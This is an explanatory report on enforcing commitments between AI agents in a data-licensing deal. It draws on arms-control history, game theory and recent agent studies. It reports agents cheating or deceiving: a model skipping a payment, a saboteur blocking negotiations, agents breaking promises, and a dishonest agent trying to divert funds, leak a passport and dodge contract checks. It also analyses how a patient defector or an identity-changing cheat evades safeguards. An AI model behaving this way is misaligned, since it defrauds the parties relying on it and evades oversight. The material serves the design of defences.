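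Equal slices can also work if nobody knows which will be the last. In the example above, if the exchange continues after each slice with probability *q*, a cheater forfeits an expected 5 × *q*/(1 − *q*), which is at least 10 when *q* is at least 2/3. A and B could use a verifiable random draw to decide whether there will be another round, though the draw might end a deal that both wanted to continue.

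If the exchange has a fixed end, a bond can replace the threat of losing future exchanges. Each side deposits money that it loses if it cheats on any slice. The bond only has to exceed what a side could save by cheating on the last slice, so shrinking slices greatly reduce it. The table shows the minimum bond for the exchange that costs each side 100.

| Number of slices | Bond with equal slices | Bond if each slice is 2/3 of the one before |
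|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.02 |

Someone has to hold the bond, or the parties can put it in escrow run by software.

Martin and Schlag (2020) show in *Split it up to Create Incentives* that a party may not need a bond if it wouldn't bother to cheat for a very small gain. By the same arithmetic, someone who ignores gains below about 0.9 will complete an exchange split into ten shrinking slices. People might ignore such gains because they dislike breaking promises or looking greedy, but an agent told to maximise its payoff might not ignore them.

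Martin and Schlag also recommend ending with an action that is a small burden for one side but matters a great deal to the other. A car seller can hand over the papers, take the money and then give the buyer the key. A could likewise send B an encrypted file and release the key after payment. This works if most of A's burden was preparing the data. If the burden is the risk to A's customers, A takes it on only by releasing the key, so A will be tempted to keep the key. B also can't check the encrypted file before paying.

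A joint project may need a different arrangement. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) studies partners who take turns making nonrefundable contributions to a project. Under this arrangement, some worthwhile projects are never finished. The outcome is efficient if the partners instead make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. If A and B were building a shared fraud database, they would do better to pledge than to take turns paying.

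### Starting small with a stranger

These calculations assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain. In the treaties, the stages grew instead of shrinking. START's warhead limit fell by 1,200 between the first and second deadlines and by 1,950 between the second and third, and the Chemical Weapons Convention left 55% of the destruction to the last stage. The treaties' designers had to allow for inexperienced inspectors, destruction plants that had not yet been built, and partners whose intentions were uncertain. START also left each side with thousands of warheads, so being cheated at the end was less dangerous.

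If the main worry is the other side's intentions, starting with small stakes can reveal some cheats before much is at risk. A research project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of arms treaties, where a huge, quick agreement could be disastrous for a country that complied while the other cheated. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson studies partners who don't know each other's incentives. The stakes between them generally grow over time, and two partners who would both benefit from lasting cooperation can achieve it however pessimistic they are at first. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) finds a similar pattern when one side supplies information and the conflict of interest may be large.

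Experiments offer some support for raising stakes gradually. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), groups succeeded only if every member contributed. Groups that raised the stake gradually coordinated better at high stakes than groups that started high or started low and then jumped. But players gained nothing by betraying partners who contributed, so the game tests confidence in others more than resistance to temptation. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, also cite an experiment with a two-round prisoner's dilemma, which does involve temptation. Players who could choose the stakes kept the first round small to achieve cooperation.

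Starting small has another advantage when agents can change identities. If everyone gives newcomers only small deals, an agent that cheats and returns under a new name has to go through the small deals again.

### Releasing the data in instalments

In the data deal, A could release the file in slices, sending each new slice only after B has paid for the last. The whole file is worth 8 to B and its price is 5, so to keep B paying, each slice has to be at least 5/8 the size of the one before, and the first can be up to 37.5% of the file. Providing the whole file costs A 2, so A never risks more than 0.75 on an unpaid slice. This assumes that every record is equally valuable. If the first third of the file is enough to build a good fraud detector, B has little reason to pay for the rest, and A has to start with a smaller slice.

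AI agents can divide an exchange into many more steps than states can. START's deadlines were two years or more apart, while two agents could exchange 20 slices in a few seconds. If each slice were a third smaller than the one before, only 0.03% of the deal would remain after the twentieth. Payment fees would limit the number of steps, but the agents could keep a running balance and settle it whenever it reached an agreed amount.

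However, a staged exchange can't usefully go faster than the checks between stages. A's agent can confirm a payment almost immediately, but if B misuses the data for marketing, weeks may pass before one of A's invented customers receives an offer. An agent that releases a slice every second would hand over the entire file before that evidence could arrive, so fast instalments protect A's payment but do little to protect its customers.

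A also cannot take a slice back. In an ordinary exchange, a party that cheats gains one slice and loses the rest, but B can collect and pay for the whole file as agreed and then start using it for marketing. No schedule for a fixed file can prevent this, because A has nothing left to withhold after releasing the last slice.

A could instead sell fresh records every month with no agreed end date. Suppose B gains 0.3 a month from using them properly and could make 4 by misusing everything it has collected. If the arrangement has a 95% chance of continuing each month, B's expected future gain from proper use is 0.3 × 0.95/0.05 = 5.7, so B would lose more than it gained from misuse if A would discover it and stop supplying data. If the chance is 90%, the expected future gain is only 2.7, and B would do better by misusing the records. Old customer records also lose value, so the gain from misuse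 doesn't grow without limit.

Some things can't be divided. Half a password is useless, and so is half of an exclusive licence. A also can't usefully sell a tenth of a trained fraud model's weights. It can sell a limited number of queries, but B may be able to train a copy on the answers. If an indivisible item makes up most of the value, exchanging the rest in small steps provides little security.

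### An agent that waits for the big stake

A patient defector complies while the stakes are small and cheats once they are large enough. Hua and Watson's model shows how slowly A would have to raise the stakes to expose such an agent early.

Suppose that cooperating at a stake of *s* earns each side *s* a month. B can instead betray A for a one-time gain of 20*s*, which ends the relationship. A payoff next month is worth 90% as much to B as one today. Cooperating for ever at a constant stake is then worth 10*s* to B, so B is bound to betray A eventually. If the next stake is *s*′, B chooses between

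betraying now: 20*s*

waiting a month: *s* + 0.9 × 20*s*′

B betrays now only if *s*′ is less than 19/18 of *s*, so A can't raise the stake by more than about 5.6% a month. At 5.5% a month, a tenfold increase takes about three and a half years. If A raises the stake faster, B behaves perfectly until it stops rising.

A can't expose a patient defector just by trading more often, because a thousand honest exchanges in an hour delay its defection by only an hour. When Hua and Watson let the time between rounds shrink towards zero, the stake still had to rise gradually.

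A very patient agent may prefer to cooperate forever if the relationship has no end, because it values the future so highly. Its patience becomes dangerous for A when the deal has a known end, or when one step is worth more than everything that follows.

This is also why A learns so little about the last step from a clean record. Suppose 10% of agents would steal the full file, but none of them would cheat on a small slice. After 1,000 honest slices, the chance that B would steal the file is still 10%, because honest and dishonest agents have behaved identically. If half of the thieves would have cheated on an earlier slice, the chance falls to about 5%.

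A good schedule makes cheating unprofitable at every step, so even an agent with no scruples completes it. The better A designs the slices, then, the less it can infer from B's honest behavior. A shouldn't reward B's perfect record by sending the whole file at once, because B's agent would then face a temptation it hadn't faced in any earlier step.

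## Confidence-building measures and reputation

A's schedule of instalments limits what B can take at once, but A still has to interpret what B does between instalments. A sudden burst of queries from B's agent could be the start of a breach or a routine software test. States had the same problem with military exercises, since an army gathering to practise looks much like one preparing to invade. They responded partly with confidence-building measures, agreeing to make their routine activity predictable so that anything unusual would stand out. These measures did not limit weapons.

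### Exercises, ships and flights

The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, included the first Europe-wide rules on military exercises. The same states agreed on much stricter rules in Stockholm in 1986. The table compares the two sets of rules, based on the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
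|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Exercises covered | more than 25,000 troops | at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Foreign observers | optional | compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Forecasts | none | yearly calendar, and two years' warning above 75,000 troops |
| Inspections | none | up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |
| Soviet territory covered | within 250 km of its European borders | as far as the Urals |

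Under the Stockholm rules, a country with doubts about another's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours and give them 48 hours to look around, even if it disputed their reasons for coming. A government planning a surprise attack would have to announce its troop movements six weeks early, or break the rule and risk an inspection. A country didn't have to give advance notice of an exercise that also surprised its own troops, an exemption that caused trouble later.

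In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. A year later they promised not to make simulated attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement did not directly affect the size or weaponry of either side's forces.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow later added links with Paris and London. Hotline messages are non-binding and unverified, but they can help when both sides want to avoid a war and one of them needs to explain an accident.

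Observation flights took much longer to arrange. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed an "open skies" agreement that would let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet Union denounced it as an attempt to legitimise espionage, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's report *CSBMs in the New Europe*. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows such flights by unarmed aircraft, was not signed until 1992.

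### What the measures achieved

SIPRI calls the record of the Helsinki rules between 1975 and 1985 "generally disappointing". The Soviet bloc formally complied, but its notices were incomplete and it rarely invited observers from NATO. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81, the notification procedures became a way to put pressure on Poland.

The Stockholm rules did better. In April 1988 a British minister told parliament that there had been nine inspections and no evidence of a violation (Hansard, 1988). Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, concluded from the reports of 18 inspections that countries had wanted to follow the rules, despite rumours that some had ignored their spirit. But East–West relations were improving quickly then, so the clean record may only mean that nobody was planning an attack.

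The evidence for the Incidents at Sea Agreement is somewhat stronger. According to a review on the news site Khabarhub, the historian David Winkler shows in *Incidents at Sea* (2017) that incidents fell sharply in number and severity after 1972. Winkler thinks the agreement lasted because the two sides met every year to review it and communicated through naval attachés instead of diplomats. Relations were also improving in 1972, which may explain part of the decline. But the agreement survived after relations worsened again. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* reports that the American and Russian navies still held their annual review in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea. Incidents did not stop altogether, and the Naval Historical Foundation's review of Winkler's book mentions more than 300 since 1972, including some with the Chinese navy.

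The Stockholm rules became the Vienna Document, which states last updated in 2011. It lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers. Russia avoided these limits by dividing large exercises into smaller ones and calling others surprise readiness checks, which the old exemption covered. Russia also under-reported its troop numbers, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond Zapad 2017*.

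In January 2022, Latvia asked to inspect Russian activity around a joint exercise with Belarus. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and invaded Ukraine the next month. In March 2023 it confirmed that it would no longer send yearly information about its forces. Rosa-Hernández (2023), in *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, argues that the Vienna Document's rules did little to prevent the invasion but made it easier for other countries to call out the build-up. The Open Skies Treaty had also weakened before the invasion, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

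A refused inspection is usually poor evidence of bad intentions. Russia's refusal in 2022 was stronger evidence, because it had accepted a Swiss inspection near Ukraine's border the previous spring. But Russia had been hiding the size of its exercises for years, and most of them had not led to an invasion, so one more refusal stood out less than it should have. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) argues that confidence-building measures work only if breaking the rules has clear consequences.

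### When a gesture reassures

Following a rule reassures others only if a party with bad intentions would have had too much to lose by following it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this idea as a two-round game. A trustworthy player prefers to cooperate if the other does, while a cheat prefers to exploit a cooperator. Neither player knows which type the other is. The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second, and *t* is the chance that the other player is trustworthy.

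Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this game with payoffs equivalent to these:

| | Trustworthy player gets | Cheat gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a cooperator | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates and the other exploits it | −1 | −1 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |

A cheat that cooperates in the first round gives up α. In return, it has a chance *t* of exploiting a trusting partner for 2 in the second, so it won't bother to pretend if α is at least 2*t*. A trustworthy player risks losing α to a cheat, but if it meets another trustworthy player it gains α now and 2 later. When *t* is below ½, first-round cooperation therefore identifies the trustworthy players if

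2*t* ≤ α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

If a third of players are trustworthy, the first round has to be between 0.67 and 2 times as important as the second. If a tenth are trustworthy, the range is 0.2 to 0.25. Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a suitable gesture, however suspicious they are at first. That's true in the model, but when trust is low the range is so narrow that a state that slightly misjudged the other side would miss it.

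Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all students, play the game for small sums. As the theory predicts, trustworthy pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Trustworthy players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence of trustworthiness. But people cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When only a third of players were trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

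By this logic, the Soviet Union's agreement to on-site inspections in 1986 was more reassuring than a decade of notices under the Helsinki Final Act. An aggressor can give incomplete notice with little risk to its plans, but admitting foreign inspectors could ruin a surprise attack.

### Notices, error reports and practice deals

A could ask B to announce unusual actions in advance, such as a large query or a move to a new server. Suppose B's agent misuses the data on 1% of days, always with a burst of queries, and has an innocent burst on 5% of the other days. About one burst in six is a breach. If B announces nine out of ten innocent bursts and none of the breaches, about two out of three unannounced bursts are breaches. B could announce breaches too, so A should examine some of the announced bursts closely, as the Stockholm observers did with military exercises.

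The contract also has to close the loopholes that Russia used. If B must announce any query for more than 1,000 records, its agent can avoid this by sending a hundred smaller queries within seconds, so the threshold should apply to the weekly total for all of B's agents. B may sometimes have a real emergency and no time to give notice, but A should inspect every emergency B claims.

B also needs a way to report a mistake before it looks like a breach, much as the two navies had their own channel. ContractSim's agents couldn't talk after signing, although many of the suppliers' breaches were planning failures that they might have explained. B will report a mistake only if it loses less by reporting than by staying silent. With a 20% chance of detection and a loss of 4 if caught, B loses 0.8 on average by staying silent, so the penalty for a reported mistake has to be below 0.8. But then B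 would still gain from a deliberate violation worth 1, even if it confessed afterwards. A can prevent this by also making B hand over whatever it gained, though that is difficult if B has gained knowledge.

Practice deals need higher stakes than the name suggests, because a cheat would complete a free trial or an exchange of ten records, as the patient defector does. If A thinks a third of agents like B's are trustworthy, and the payoffs resemble those in the experiment, the practice deal has to be at least two-thirds as large as the real one. Kydd's theory also assumes that some players prefer to keep their word when the other side does. An agent instructed only to maximise its payoff may lack this preference and so be a cheat, and B can turn a trustworthy agent into a cheat by changing its prompt after the practice deal.

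A could also share incident records with other firms that deal with B. One stray marketing offer might be a coincidence, but five firms with the same complaint would have a stronger case. Because a competitor could file false complaints, each report should include evidence that others can check, such as messages signed by B's agent.

### Trust scores in repeated negotiations

Language models can judge each other from past dealings, but they don't necessarily use those judgements well. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over projects such as a delivery scheme. A deal had to settle five issues with four options each and win four of the five votes within 15 rounds. One agent's hidden goal was to make every negotiation fail.

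Five agents, four honest and one a saboteur, played a series of 20 games together, and the researchers ran each series ten times. After every game, each agent gave the others a trust score from 0 to 1, and it remembered only these scores in the next game. Every game had at least one deal that met all four honest agents' minimum demands and could pass without the saboteur's vote.

The agents soon identified the saboteur. In the main setting, where two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. The table shows how often negotiations ended in a deal when the agents chose their own scoring criteria. "Advice" means instructions on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

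| | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Scores and advice | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Random scores and advice | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |

Scores alone never produced a statistically significant improvement, although a modest one could easily have been missed with ten series per condition. Adding advice raised the agreement rate by up to 23 points over having no scores, and random scores didn't produce the same gains. When advised Grok agents were given the scores that unadvised agents had formed, agreement with one hard bargainer was 16.5 to 30.5 points above the unadvised agents' rate, depending on the scoring method. This shows that the unadvised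 agents' scores were good enough, but that those agents weren't using them well.

Most failures were decided by one vote. A deal could survive only one rejection, and the saboteur supplied it, so a single honest holdout could block the deal. In the main setting, about 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores included a deal blocked this way, as did up to 48% of Grok's. The holdout usually identified the saboteur correctly, but it recognised its own vote as decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

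This may be a weakness of particular models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning switched on, agreed in about 95% of games without any scores, so the researchers concentrated on the two models with room to improve. The saboteur was also easy to identify because it tried to block every deal. A cheat that behaved well until the stakes were high would leave much less evidence. Still, A should give its agent a rule for using B's score, such as requiring a larger deposit from any agent that scores below 0.6.

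Other researchers have given reputation a more direct role. Sarker and colleagues cite RepuNet, a 2026 system in which agents track their peers' reputations in social dilemmas, games where selfish choices hurt the group. Its developers present reputation as a solution when cooperation collapses. Most earlier work only observed how trust developed, for example among agents drafting laws together (2025) or playing repeated rounds of Avalon, a game of secret roles (2026). In ContractSim, just warning a model that it might lose future contracts sharply reduced defection, so an agent's reputation may influence its behavior even if its partners use that reputation poorly.

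### Records that a cheat can replace

The saboteur kept the same name for all 20 games, but a real agent might not. One of the study's scoring methods, the beta reputation system, shows why this matters. Leaving out its adjustments for older evidence and the length of each game, the score is

(good observations + 1) / (all observations + 2)

An agent with two good observations and eight bad ones scores 3/12, or 0.25. A newcomer scores 0.5, so the agent can double its score by changing its name. In the main setting, this method gave honest agents average scores of 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur 0.42 to 0.51. From the score alone, A couldn't have distinguished a known saboteur from a stranger. Starting newcomers near zero would remove the reward for changing names, but honest newcomers would also have to build their scores from there.

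A cheat may also be able to buy a good record. If an account with a thousand honest deals costs 3 and gives access to data worth 8, buying the account in order to cheat is profitable, so the record offers A no reassurance. B can also copy an agent with an excellent history, give the copy new instructions and let it use the same name. The history then describes a different agent from the one A is dealing with.

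Being able to start again also limits the penalty for cheating, because B can't lose more from a bad record than the price of a new identity. In the original deal, *p* × *L* had to exceed 5. If a new identity costs 2 and B has nothing else to lose, *L* is at most 2, and even certain detection wouldn't deter B. Tying the record to firm B instead of its agent raises this limit, since founding a new company and winning customers takes much longer than generating a new key.

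A deposit can help even when A doesn't know who is behind the agent. Suppose B deposits 12 for a month and loses it if A detects a breach, which A has a 50% chance of doing. Cheating then costs B 6 on average, more than the 5 it would gain. An honest B gets the money back and loses only a month's interest, which is 0.12 at a rate of 1% a month. The deposit therefore costs a cheat about 50 times as much as it costs an honest firm, as long as A rarely raises a false alarm.

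## Contracts that block a breach before it happens

A deposit penalizes B after a breach but doesn't prevent one. States could rarely prevent breaches of arms control agreements either, because no outsider controlled a government's missile factories. But an AI agent acts only through software, so the two firms can agree on a program that carries out the deal itself or blocks any action the deal forbids.

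### Escrow run by software

The simplest contract of this kind is escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have met the agreed conditions. The third party can be a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of one agent hiring another to do a computation. The hiring agent deposits the payment, the other submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and pays out. The agents don't have to trust each other, but they do have to trust the program's code.

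Escrow would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from skipping the last payment in ContractSim, because the money would already have left its account. In the data deal, escrow removes B's option not to pay, but A could still send a useless file and earn 5 instead of 3. The program can compare the file's hash with one that A registered earlier, though a match shows only that A sent the file it had registered. B could reduce the risk by testing a random sample of records before the program releases the money.

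### A board game with enforceable promises

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforceable contracts help language models cooperate. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Most squares are red or blue, and moving onto one uses up a chip of the same colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue chips, so an agent may need the other's chips to get across. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. An agent that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

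In the version that tests commitment, players can't swap chips immediately. Instead, they promise to supply the chips for some of each other's moves later, and each can refuse when those moves come up. Six models from 2025 played on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself.

Without contracts, players withheld 32% of the promised help on average. Haiku 4.5 withheld 1% and Qwen-3-30B withheld 94%. These figures include promises that a player couldn't keep because it had run out of the right chips. The prompt told the agents that they were selfish and should cooperate only if they would strictly benefit, so the rates are weak evidence of how the models behave under other instructions.

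The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into code, listing which player would supply the chips for which square. Once both players had approved the list, the game's software moved the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero. In a plain-language version, the negotiation served as the contract, and a judge model reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move.

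The table shows the results on the 20 boards where each player needed the other's chips.

| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Compiled to code | 79% |
| Plain language | 46% |

The judge's mistakes don't seem to explain why plain-language contracts did worse than no contracts. It made three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, although that count leaves out moves it wrongly rejected. The contracts were also about as generous in both versions, covering roughly 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so the players had to arrange more help during the game.

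Agents with a plain-language contract proposed 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 under the code contract, and accepted about half as many. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in their reasoning 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the code contract. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the plain-language contract and stopped looking for the rest of the help they needed. This fits the numbers but doesn't explain why the form of the contract mattered. Perhaps a gap is easier to notice in a short list of squares than in a long conversation that ends in agreement.

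The code contract also protected an agent whose partner broke most of its promises. When Qwen-3-30B moved first and there was no contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1, which kept 34 of its 43. Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the code contract, Qwen-3-30B averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5, so Qwen-3-30B also had a reason to sign.

On boards where only one player needed help, the code contract raised that player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the other player's. Similarly, if A could easily find another buyer, it might see little point in a contract designed to protect B.

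### Checking messages before delivery

CT-Bench could enforce contracts perfectly because the game's software held every chip and controlled every move. Software that connects two real agents may control only their messages. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) puts a program between two negotiating agents to check each message against a set of rules before delivering it. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to the sender. A rule might require agents to take turns making offers, keep the deadline fixed, or stop a sealed bid from reaching other bidders before an auction closes.

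They tested this with two small Llama models. In each negotiation, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and the two agents preferred different goods. An even split of both goods would have given 75% of the maximum joint value. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each model.

Requiring a fixed message format was enough to produce a deal every time, compared with 90% and 93% of the time for the two models in free conversation. Also checking the messages barely changed the average joint value, which went from 75.8% to 78.2% of the maximum for one model and from 83.5% to 82.8% for the other. The checks made the first model's results noticeably more consistent. The second model's results also varied slightly less, but with 30 negotiations that difference could easily be chance.

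A fixed format can at least make clear whether a deal exists. In one of the free conversations, an agent made a counter-offer and ended the same message with "ACCEPT". But Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their program can't catch manipulation in a message that follows the rules. B's agent could make a correctly formatted offer while lying about its plans for the data.

### A proof with every action

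In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a design in which an agent must prove that each action will keep to the contract before the action can run. They adapted the idea from a 1997 technique in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent. The contract has clauses, which must hold at every moment, and a goal, which triggers payment when it is met.

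| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clauses | Commit at most €2,000, including fees; send the passport only to the consulate; book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Goal | Confirmed rooms for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Escrow | €300, which goes to the agency when its agent proves the goal |
| Refund | If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

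The contract works like this:

1. Both sides use remote attestation to confirm that a server is running the agreed enforcement software, which the researchers call the Airlock. The Airlock takes custody of the fee and the passport.
2. The agency's agent runs in a sealed environment inside the Airlock. It can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools, such as one for booking hotels.
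3. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it submits a formal proof that the clauses will hold throughout the action.
4. The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message.
5. Between requests, the Airlock checks whether it needs to end the contract, for example because the deadline is close.
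6. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the escrow without asking the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a dishonest agent. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. An AI model that both sides chose in advance then rates the Belvedere 5, and this rating is recorded, so asking again gives the same result. The agent books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for €900. Later, an email arrives with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this without having to recognise the email as a trick. The agent also tries to collect its fee early, but the Airlock blocks the payment until the consulate has granted the visa.

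The agent can't always see the whole situation, since the Airlock hides the passport's contents, for example. Its proof therefore has to cover every current state that is consistent with the clauses and with what the agent can see. For each of these states, the agent must prove that

the action has at least one possible outcome, and every state it could lead to satisfies the clauses

Without the requirement of at least one outcome, an action would pass whenever the tool's description listed no outcomes for it, because it would be trivially true that all of them satisfied the clauses. The agent also has to consider states partway through the action, such as a payment that the bank has received but not confirmed.

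If the agent has already committed *b* euros of the budget and wants to make a payment of up to *q*, it has to prove that *b* + *q* ≤ 2,000. The Airlock adds *q* to its ledger before it contacts the payment company, because a charge could arrive before the confirmation does.

A fixed limit of €600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would block a stay of one night at €900 followed by two at €500, which would cost only €1,900 in total. With proofs, the agent can follow any plan it can show is within the budget.

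### What the theorem covers

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, whatever the agent requests and however it produces its proofs. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every action the Airlock accepts or takes by itself leads only to states that also satisfy them. This argument does not depend on the agent's intentions, so it applies equally to honest, confused and malicious agents. They also proved that the Airlock never releases the escrow unless the goal holds.

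This avoids the main difficulty with reading another agent's program, because nobody has to predict what a neural network will do. The agency can keep its model's weights secret, and a different AI system can write the proofs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the family gets its trip. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, and Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet tested how often this would happen or how much work it would take to write good contracts. The paper also covers only one acting agent under one contract, while A and B would each have an agent acting.

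The guarantee also depends on the proof checker and the rest of the Airlock working as designed, and on the tools' descriptions being accurate. If the payment company lets charges exceed their limit by 5% and its tool's description doesn't mention this, the agent could prove that it was within the €2,000 budget while the family paid €2,100. Similarly, a hotel can issue an authentic confirmation and later cancel the room.

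The agent must also be unable to bypass the Airlock. If it had its own access to the payment account, it could spend money without proving anything. It could also leak information if its model ran on another company's servers, because that company would receive whatever the agent sent to the model.

Finally, the clauses have to capture what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent could fulfil every term and deliver a useless trip, and the Airlock would still pay the agent. The hotel ratings have a similar weakness, since a hotel could write its description to sway the model that rates it. The parties can test that model on misleading descriptions before they sign, but the theorem doesn't show whether the model's ratings are any good.

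### Which promises software can secure

A could put the customer file in an Airlock and let B's fraud program read it there. The Airlock could block some breaches but not others.

| Promise | Can the Airlock block a breach? |
|---|---|
| B pays for its access | Yes, because the money is already in escrow |
| Only the declared fraud program reads the file | Yes, as long as the file stays inside |
| B's access ends on day 30 | Yes |
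| B deletes a copy that A sent it earlier | No, because that copy is on B's machines |
| A's customer records are genuine | No, because this is a fact about the outside world |
| B uses the results only to detect fraud | No, once the results have left |

The Airlock makes the 30-day limit much easier to enforce, because B never receives a copy that it would have to delete. A has to arrange this before it shares anything.

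B still has to take some results out for the deal to be useful to it. Suppose the fraud program returns one yes-or-no flag for each of 10,000 customers. The flags amount to at most 1,250 bytes, far too little to contain the file. But B could write the program to flag wealthy customers instead of suspicious ones and use the results for marketing. B would still be running the program it declared, and every action could satisfy the clauses. A could add a clause requiring an agreed expert to approve the program's purpose, but B might mislead the expert, just as a hotel might mislead the model that rates it.

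So A still needs inspections for the promises in the lower half of the table. It could check a random sample of flagged customers against later fraud reports, and B could check a sample of A's records against another source. The Airlock makes A's inspections easier because it keeps a log that both firms can read but not rewrite. The log shows every request the Airlock accepted, so A's inspectors can concentrate on what B did with the results.

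The contract between A and B doesn't protect anyone else. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that reliable commitments can also support harmful coordination and make threats more credible. An Airlock could enforce a price-fixing agreement just as reliably as a data licence, so A and B shouldn't be the only ones who decide which contracts it may run.

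## Who inspects, and what follows a violation

Enforcement software can control what B's agent does with A's data, but someone still has to inspect what B does with the results. If A is the inspector, B may suspect A of looking for an excuse to claim the deposit. Finding a violation also helps A little unless B loses something because of it.

### Rivals, agencies and borrowed inspectors

States have used three kinds of inspector. The parties to a treaty can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. They can set up a new body, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Or they can use an existing body, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 does with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957.

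In April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms from about 30 agreements in *Who Watches?*, using the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms from two-party agreements. In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspected in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

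But rivals tended to check each other more thoroughly. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections started automatically. The 1991 START treaty scored 59 and New START 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which never got a verification protocol, scored 19. The scores depend on how the researchers weighted the features, but they found weaker verification in multilateral agreements even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

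Many arms control agreements have no inspector. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements by their level of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40%, had none. The number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to zero in the 2000s.

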